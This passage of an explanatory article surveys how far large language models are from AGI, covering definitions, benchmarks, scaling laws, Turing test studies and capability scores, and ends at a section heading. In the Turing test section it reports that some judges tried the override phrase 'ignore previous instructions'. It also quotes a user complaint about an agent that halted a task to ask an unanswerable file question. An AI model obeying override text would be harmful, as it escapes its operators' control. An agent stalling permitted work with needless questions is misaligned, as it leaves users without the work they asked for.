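# How far large language models are from artificial general intelligence, and what analogies about step-by-step progress can show

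## What does it mean to be near to or far from AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, from reading and arithmetic to planning a project and learning an unfamiliar job. Several large AI companies say they aim to build such a system. Much of their work goes into large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People disagree about how far these models are from AGI, partly because they define AGI differently and mean different things by "far".

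### How developers build and use a large language model

An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text, using an enormous collection of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. To write, the model repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the text.

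Predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). For example, a model that has to continue "The patient was allergic to penicillin, so the doctor prescribed" will do better if its parameters encode something about antibiotics as well as grammar. But the loss is a poor guide to how much of that knowledge adds up to general intelligence. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast told Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the loss improves from model to model but is just a number. Legg said progress toward AGI is hard to measure because tests are easiest to build for one specific thing, and AGI is about generality.

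After this training, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce five more, as a quiz page would. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the LLM's parameters so that it produces answers the second model rates highly. Another stage uses reinforcement learning on problems that software can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the steps that led to correct results more likely. This method needs a checker, which is easy to write for algebra but hard to write for a marketing plan.

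Developers also run LLMs as agents. The model issues commands, such as a web search or a file edit, and the software around it carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. This repeats until the task ends. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so whatever it works out during the task survives only as text, either in its current input or in notes that the software saves.

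### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used it to mean AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples range from organising a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious.

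Legg independently came up with the same name in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg. The book, published in 2007, emphasized self-understanding, self-control and learning to solve problems unknown when the system was created. Legg usually defines AGI more simply, as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about LLMs, quotes a newer wording from Legg, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that humans can typically do, and complains that it moves the goalposts.

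OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", which is a different claim, and Altman, its chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* (2026) without defining the term. The charter's definition has the advantage of referring to something measurable. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system may be able to do valuable work but earn nothing because the law or public opinion prevents its use.

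Their own proposal, also from Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it performs well. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a few tasks, while an early chatbot was mediocre at many. At the "Emerging" level, a system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" at least the 90th. The summary at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the remaining two levels as the 99th percentile and better than everyone. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. To count as AGI at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

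Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from human intelligence testing instead. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%. Three concern memory: working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them. The other seven are mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, hearing and vision. All ten come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on a century of test data. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised job knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds this scheme precise except that it does not settle whether good answers to prompts are enough to count as AGI.

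The most demanding definition comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the post gives a different threshold, which is beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The forecasters also had to predict the year in which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the year the system arrives.

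| Definition | Tasks | People for comparison | Standard of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Nearly all industrial and military work that needs a human mind | Whoever does the work now | Usable in their place; no figure |
| Legg, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | Cognitive things people can typically do | People in general | Able to do them; no figure |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Outperforms them with high autonomy; no figure |
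| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Adults who have the skill | At least the 50th percentile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Full marks on all ten |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professionals, at their 2025 level | Better on at least 90% of each occupation's tasks |

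Definitions of AGI differ enough to determine whether a model qualifies before anyone tests it. Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition at their "Competent" level and OpenAI's at the level that starts at the 99th percentile, so a system that only matches the median skilled adult could meet the first definition and fall 49 percentile points short of the second. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig were already calling LLMs AGI in 2023 under the loosest definition, which requires only breadth.

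None of the six specifies how often a system must get the same task right over repeated attempts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 90% is a share of tasks, not a success rate. Reliability matters particularly for LLMs because, as Burnell and colleagues warn, repeated runs of one task can give wildly different results. Even a 90% success rate would be too low for some jobs, such as bookkeeping. The six also don't specify how long a task may last. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does include task length. It defines AGI as automating the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, "including complex, months-long projects".

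### Three kinds of distance

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still mean different things by how far away it is. Some mean the capability gap, the difference between what current systems can do and what the definition requires. Others mean the route question, whether improving present methods would close the gap or a different method is needed. Many mean the time to AGI, the number of years until some system meets the definition, which depends on the gap, the route and the pace of work.

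According to METR, some people expect a few more years of scaling (more parameters, data and computation with broadly the same method) to be enough to reach AGI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. METR also mentions that AI systems might come to automate much of AI research, which could shorten the time to AGI on either view.

A hypothetical case shows how the size of the gap to AGI, the route to closing it and the time needed can differ. Suppose that AGI means passing 100 office tasks. Model A passes 97 and fails the other three because it cannot retain what a customer told it last month. Neither more data nor a larger network has made any difference. Model B passes 40, including the three that A fails. The 60 it fails are calculations and form-filling that software can check, and its developers have only just begun training on them. Eighteen months later, B passes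 all 100 and A still passes 97. At the first test, B was therefore much nearer to AGI in time, even though its gap was much larger. If B's developers had run out of money that week, B would have reached AGI years later, with no change in its gap or route at the time of the test.

Percentages make it easy to forget this. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a score of 57%, with zero out of ten for long-term memory storage. A later model could reach 90% by earning full marks on everything else. We could not tell from that score whether the last ten points would take six months or thirty years.

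Forecast dates for AGI depend on how it is defined. Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, at 50% by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects "full AGI", which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

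### Benchmarks and what distorts them

Most estimates of the capability gap rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists GSM8K among the benchmarks usually used to test LLMs, along with MMLU, HumanEval, GPQA and MATH, and observes that people take results across such sets of benchmarks as evidence for or against general intelligence. But in the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), David Rein, the lead author of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, says that the benchmarks companies report are reasonable for comparing models but "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world".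 In the same article, computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo points out that many developers publish a single accuracy figure per benchmark, which hides the kinds of question a model got wrong.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If five models get 97, 98, 98, 98 and 99 out of 100, and the answer key has two mistakes in it, the ranking is noise. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but its scores do not continue the old scale. Saturation shows that models have mastered, or nearly mastered, the benchmark's tasks, but not how far they are from AGI, because the test's writers chose what the maximum score would require.

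Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, which inflates its score. If the training text included a web page with a riddle and its solution, a model that answers the riddle correctly may be recalling the solution. Outsiders can often only suspect contamination, not confirm it. OpenAI's model o3 solved more than a quarter of FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems take professional mathematicians hours, and Science News reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data while developing o3. This access makes the score hard to interpret, though it does not prove that the problems influenced training. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets for this reason. ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no training text can contain the outcomes.

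A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. The same LLM may multiply two twelve-digit numbers incorrectly on its own but get the answer right every time with a harness that runs code. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the LLM with this improvement to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They would still test the whole system, partly because companies often do not disclose how its parts fit together, and partly because a score for the model alone would not represent what customers use. For a fair comparison, they also want the human volunteers to have the same instructions and tools. The measured gap between the system and people therefore depends on what the people are given.

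## What did each step from early chatbots to today's models add?

Early chatbots followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Neural networks trained on text later replaced those rules altogether, so today's chatbots did not come from steady improvement of the early ones. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, most of the gains came from scaling. Since then, much of the progress has come from further kinds of training and better harnesses.

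| Step | What became possible | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA (1966) | Replies that keep a conversation going | Hand-written rules |
| Later scripted chatbots | Conversation on more topics | More rules |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Paragraphs on almost any subject | New method: a network trained to predict text |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Doing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt | Scaling |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Answering ordinary questions from the public | Further training on human feedback |
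| GPT-4 (2023) | Useful step-by-step working | Mostly scaling |
| o1 (2024) | Longer problems in mathematics and programming | Reinforcement learning and more computation per answer |
| Agents | Tasks that take hours and involve files and tools | Harnesses, with models trained to use them |

### Hand-written rules

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Each rule paired a pattern to look for in the user's sentence with a template for the reply. For example, a rule might pair "I am" followed by any words with "How long have you been" followed by the same words. If a user types "I am worried about my exams", the program copies the words after "I am", changes "my" to "your" and prints "How long have you been worried about your exams?" The same rule turns "I am the Eiffel Tower" into "How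 long have you been the Eiffel Tower?" If no pattern matches, the program prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

People attributed human-like feelings to the early chatbot ELIZA, according to *Learning the Treatment Process in Radiotherapy Using an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Chatbot*. Because of this tendency, called the ELIZA effect, a user's impression of a chatbot is weak evidence of what it can do.

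Later chatbots could respond on many more subjects because programmers wrote many more rules. ALICE, which Richard Wallace began in 1995, had thousands of patterns. But someone still had to anticipate each kind of sentence, and a rule about football didn't help with a question about tax.

### Trained networks and scaling

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next token instead of giving it rules for replies. It used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Although other neural networks had generated text before, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says it could barely fumble through one. GPT-2 wrote about subjects nobody had scripted. It used nothing from ELIZA, so more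 work on ELIZA's rules would have improved chatbots without bringing GPT-2 any closer.

GPT-3 kept largely the same design as GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. It could also learn from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, a prompt might list three customer complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it, and then a fourth complaint without one. The model continues the pattern by naming a department. Until then, developers had usually trained a separate model for each such task. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model retains nothing once the examples are no longer in its input.

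Researchers can predict fairly well how much scaling will reduce the loss, the measure of prediction error. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
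- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. Some of it is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable: nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is".
- A and a determine how much loss comes from the network's limited size and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for the limited amount of text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives the 2022 estimates as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (N), on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). For those values, the size term is 0.085 and the data term is 0.142, so the predicted loss is 1.921. Doubling N to 140 billion reduces the size term to 0.067 and the loss to 1.903, a fall of less than 1%. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the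 correct token rises from 14.6% to 14.9%. Even an infinitely large network would only reduce the loss to 1.836 on the same amount of text.

Doubling the text as well lowers the loss to 1.877, but takes about four times the original computation, because training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase size and text together, and that existing models had been trained on too little text for their size. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

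The replication attempt re-estimated the exponents as a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The change to a is small, and doubling N removes about 21% of the size term with either estimate. But doubling the text now removes 22% of the data term instead of 18%, which makes extra text look more useful in the long run. The method is still "widely used", according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

### Further training, reasoning and tools

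GPT-3 was awkward to use because it only continued text. For ChatGPT, OpenAI started from a newer model, GPT-3.5, trained it further on human feedback and gave it a simple chat page. People could then type a request in ordinary language instead of devising a prompt whose natural continuation was the answer. The feedback training did not need a larger network. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that in current systems the first stage of training supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

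GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI did not disclose its size, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much of the improvement came from scaling. One of its new strengths was chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Each step becomes part of the model's input, so it can use the result when it produces the next token.

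OpenAI says this ability motivated it to train models specifically for reasoning. Developers trained o1 and later reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. These models also use more computation per answer because they write much more text before giving it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 4 minutes, and that o1 could complete tasks that take 40 minutes.

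It is hard to say how much each change contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Progress sped up around then, but Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of set-up. If so, part of the acceleration reflects what developers chose to train for.

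Agents added the ability to act on files and websites over many steps. The software that runs the model, called the harness, can also start more copies of it, called subagents, for parts of the job. But a harness doesn't help much if the model is unreliable. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish the task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 82% of the time. Agents therefore depended on the earlier gains from scaling and reasoning training as well as on better software.

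On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes a complaint from Theo Browne, an early user of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models. Browne asked it to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. He found that it managed subagents "pretty well", but two hours in it stopped and prompted him to choose which of two obscurely named video files a reviewer's clips should go into, though he had no way of knowing. This is one person's experience, but a chatbot of 2022 could not have got far enough into the job to have this problem.

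### Why falling loss does not measure distance to AGI

The scaling formula predicts loss, but nobody knows which loss, if any, corresponds to AGI. E is the loss a perfect predictor would have on a particular kind of text. General intelligence can't require a loss near E, because people would do badly at guessing the next token of an arbitrary web page. It is also unclear whether a low enough loss would be sufficient for AGI, which is part of the wider question of whether scaling is enough.

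In November 2026, OpenAI nevertheless proposed loss as a common measure of progress and published figures for its models since GPT-3.5. It calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for average loss. It tested the models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing what OpenAI calls "groundbreaking results" in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.921, which was measured on different text.

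Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote the post, argues that loss could give developers "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" and a basis for agreed limits on development. His case is reasonable, because GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas loss has kept falling and new abilities have appeared as it fell. But Pachocki also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 and doesn't know what they will be. The scale therefore shows what past models could do at each loss but doesn't identify the loss at which a model would reach AGI.

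Equal falls in loss need not produce equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares prediction accuracy to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. OpenAI expects that as loss approaches its unknown minimum, smaller falls will come with larger gains in intelligence. If that is right, a flattening loss curve could mean either that progress has stalled or that abilities are growing quickly, and we couldn't tell which from the loss alone.

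Language models can become much more capable without much change in their loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Over the same period, METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that OpenAI's models could complete rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, going by Lee's figures. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI lists this as a weakness of using loss to measure intelligence, since chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

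Loss then began to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the rate at about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and 0.156 per year after February 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

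### What the Turing test results show

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question "can machines think?" A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is the person. ELIZA is still useful in such experiments because if it does well, the test is too easy.

Early LLMs had mixed results against ELIZA in the Turing test. Jones and Bergen ran a public online version of the test for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). GPT-3.5 passed in 20% of games, ELIZA in 22%, and GPT-4, with its best prompt, in 49.7%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they had judges talk to one partner at a time. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and correctly identified real humans 67% of the time.

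*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's three-party design with 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. Some models got minimal instructions, while others also got a persona prompt that told them to write like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a replication with 15-minute games. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results of that replication. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

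| System | Instructions | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | Not tested |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person significantly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. The low result for ELIZA shows that they were not just guessing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an LLM can pass for a human in a short text conversation when someone tells it how to behave.

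The Turing test results are much weaker evidence about general intelligence. GPT-4o could write computer programs and answer exam questions, which ELIZA could not, yet it scored no better on the test. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its parameters. Judges made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were about writing style. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

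*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that the design of recent experiments is more at fault than Turing's idea, because the experiments use a very simple version of the test, on which humans do not perform well. The judges' methods partly support this. Judges who typed nonsense, or tried a known trick such as telling the machine to ignore its previous instructions, identified the human most often, though few did so and they may simply have been better judges. Turing wanted a machine to imitate people in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor", but the five-minute games had a median length of eight messages.

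## How do current models score against the range of human abilities?

Two groups have designed comparisons between AI and people that are much broader than a Turing test, which covers little besides conversation. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% means AGI by their definition. Google DeepMind published a framework in March 2026 but no results for real models. On the evidence so far, LLMs have a jagged profile, meaning their abilities are far above human level in some areas and below it in others.

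Models released in 2026 appear to have no scores of this kind. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still uses their original figures.

### How GPT-5 got 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the 10 points for each ability among narrower skills. A model usually earns the points for a skill by reaching a pass mark. To earn the two common-sense points, for example, it has to score more than 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and more than 80% on a set about everyday morality, without web search. In science, it gets one point for proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology, and two points for any two of them. The top grade in an Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take in secondary school, shows proficiency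 if the model has not memorised the answers. An essay grade of 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, earns all three writing points.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None lost |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None lost |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out hidden rules |
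| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly made-up facts |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning and some perception |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music and some voice skills |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

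GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and another 10 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because the version tested could not handle images or sound.

The questions on long-term memory storage are easy for most people. One asks about the main conflict in a film that the user showed the model last weekend. Neither model earned any points, because both retained little or nothing from earlier sessions. The retrieval questions test what a model learned in training. Both models could list ideas quickly, but they got no points for avoiding false statements. For example, a model asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign should reply that he never fought there.

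Developers can work around a model's missing memory by putting old conversations into its input or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a good reason to test memory separately, but a workaround may still be enough for a particular job, such as a booking assistant that looks up a customer's address in a file as a human receptionist would.

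The pass marks have two side effects. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would gain no points for it. Improving from 84% to 86% on PIQA, however, can raise a model's total by two points. People can do the grading by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders might reach different totals. A difference of a few points between two models would therefore mean little.

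The list of abilities also affects the total. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of the paper's co-authors, has elsewhere listed 16 broad human abilities, including smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. That list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If the AGI score averaged its storage and retrieval scores into one, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57% with the same abilities.

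### How the choice of average changes the score

Adding up ten scores out of 10 gives the same result as taking the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of ten percentages. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets excellent mathematics make up for a complete lack of memory. He replaces it with a family of averages called generalized means:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

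- s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the different domains, and n is the number of domains.
- p sets how strongly a low score pulls the result down. The lower p is, the stronger the pull.

M is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n scores. When p is extremely negative, only the weakest domain matters. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M over the whole range of p from −1 to 1.

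Suppose a model scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in one:

- The arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82%.
- The geometric mean is the tenth root of 90⁹ × 10, or about 72%.
- The harmonic mean is 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 50%.

The table compares this model with Fourati's results for the two real models. He uses 58% as GPT-5's arithmetic mean, one percentage point higher than the total above.

| Average | Nine domains at 90%, one at 10% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
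|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82% | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 72% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 70% | 7% | 24% |

Choosing an average means deciding whether strengths compensate for weaknesses. They do in a pub quiz, where extra points on history make up for missing points on sport, but not in a car, where even the best engine can't make up for missing brakes. Hendrycks and colleagues lean toward the view that strengths don't compensate. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which supports using an average that penalizes weaknesses more than the one they chose. They also warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it.

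However, the coherence measure handles zeros poorly. A true geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% only because of this substitution, and it would have been about 39% if he had counted its memory storage as 1%. He also imagines a successor that scores 30% for memory storage but is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but by his formula its coherence measure would rise from 24% to about 55%. The measure is useful for exposing a severe weakness, but it is a poor guide to how much is left to do.

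Fourati considers 24% more realistic than 58% partly because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark. The comparison is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by giving each system a separate score for each of ten faculties instead of one total. The faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. They would also measure speed, but don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

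The method has three steps:

1. Test the system on many held-out (private) tasks for each faculty, and have an independent party check the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

For example, if 1,000 adults take the memory tests and a system does better than 120 of them, it is at the 12th percentile for memory. A percentile distinguishes a system that barely matches typical adults from one that beats nearly all of them, which a pass mark does not.

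Few adults would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be higher, but someone who beat the median on all ten would still be well above average overall.

There appears to be no full profile of a real model yet. The paper's three example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to create them. *Gubernaut* (2026) applies the framework, but only to an add-on that regulates an agent's simulated emotions. It measures what the add-on changes, does not cover learning, and treats reasoning as a property of the model the add-on is attached to.

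### Do models have one general ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, g, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. If LLMs had a similar factor, a single number might describe their abilities better than we would expect from their uneven scores.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looked for a general factor in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The five benchmarks count almost equally toward this factor, so it is close to a model's average score once the benchmarks are put on a common scale. That average predicts the five separate scores fairly well.

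Some of this overlap arises because newer models are better at almost everything. With that upward trend removed, the factor accounts for 77%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for a much larger set of 156 models and ten benchmarks, but does not mention removing the trend. A common factor therefore seems well established for benchmarks of this type.

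The "fall" in the title of *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is less certain. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. The paper attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise, for example by training some models particularly for programming. This is plausible, but each period included only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could have caused much of the drop. The paper calls its statistical conclusions provisional. It also suggests that a second factor is emerging, which would separate long reasoning from recall, but its significance test does not confirm this.

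The paper's method probably also largely explains the negative correlations it finds between 7 of the 10 pairs of benchmarks after subtracting the general factor. The paper concludes from these correlations that models improve at one skill at the expense of another. But if you subtract a student's average from each of her five exam marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so if she is above her average in one subject, she has to be below it elsewhere. For five exams with equally variable remainders, this alone makes the average correlation between the remainders −0.25, close to the −0.24 that the paper reports.

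A strong general factor is compatible with a jagged profile because the factor only describes how models differ from one another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so that ability doesn't contribute to the difference between them, even though both are far below people. The five benchmarks also don't test whether a model remembers a conversation from last week.

Models from 2026 also differ in what they do best. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, ranks Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at the top overall, but no model leads in every domain. Kimi K2.5 comes first in creative problem solving but is not in the top five for any other domain. Gemma 4 31B is ninth overall but is in the top five for science and technology, figurative language and humour. These rankings compare models with each other, so they do not show which abilities fall below human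 level.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

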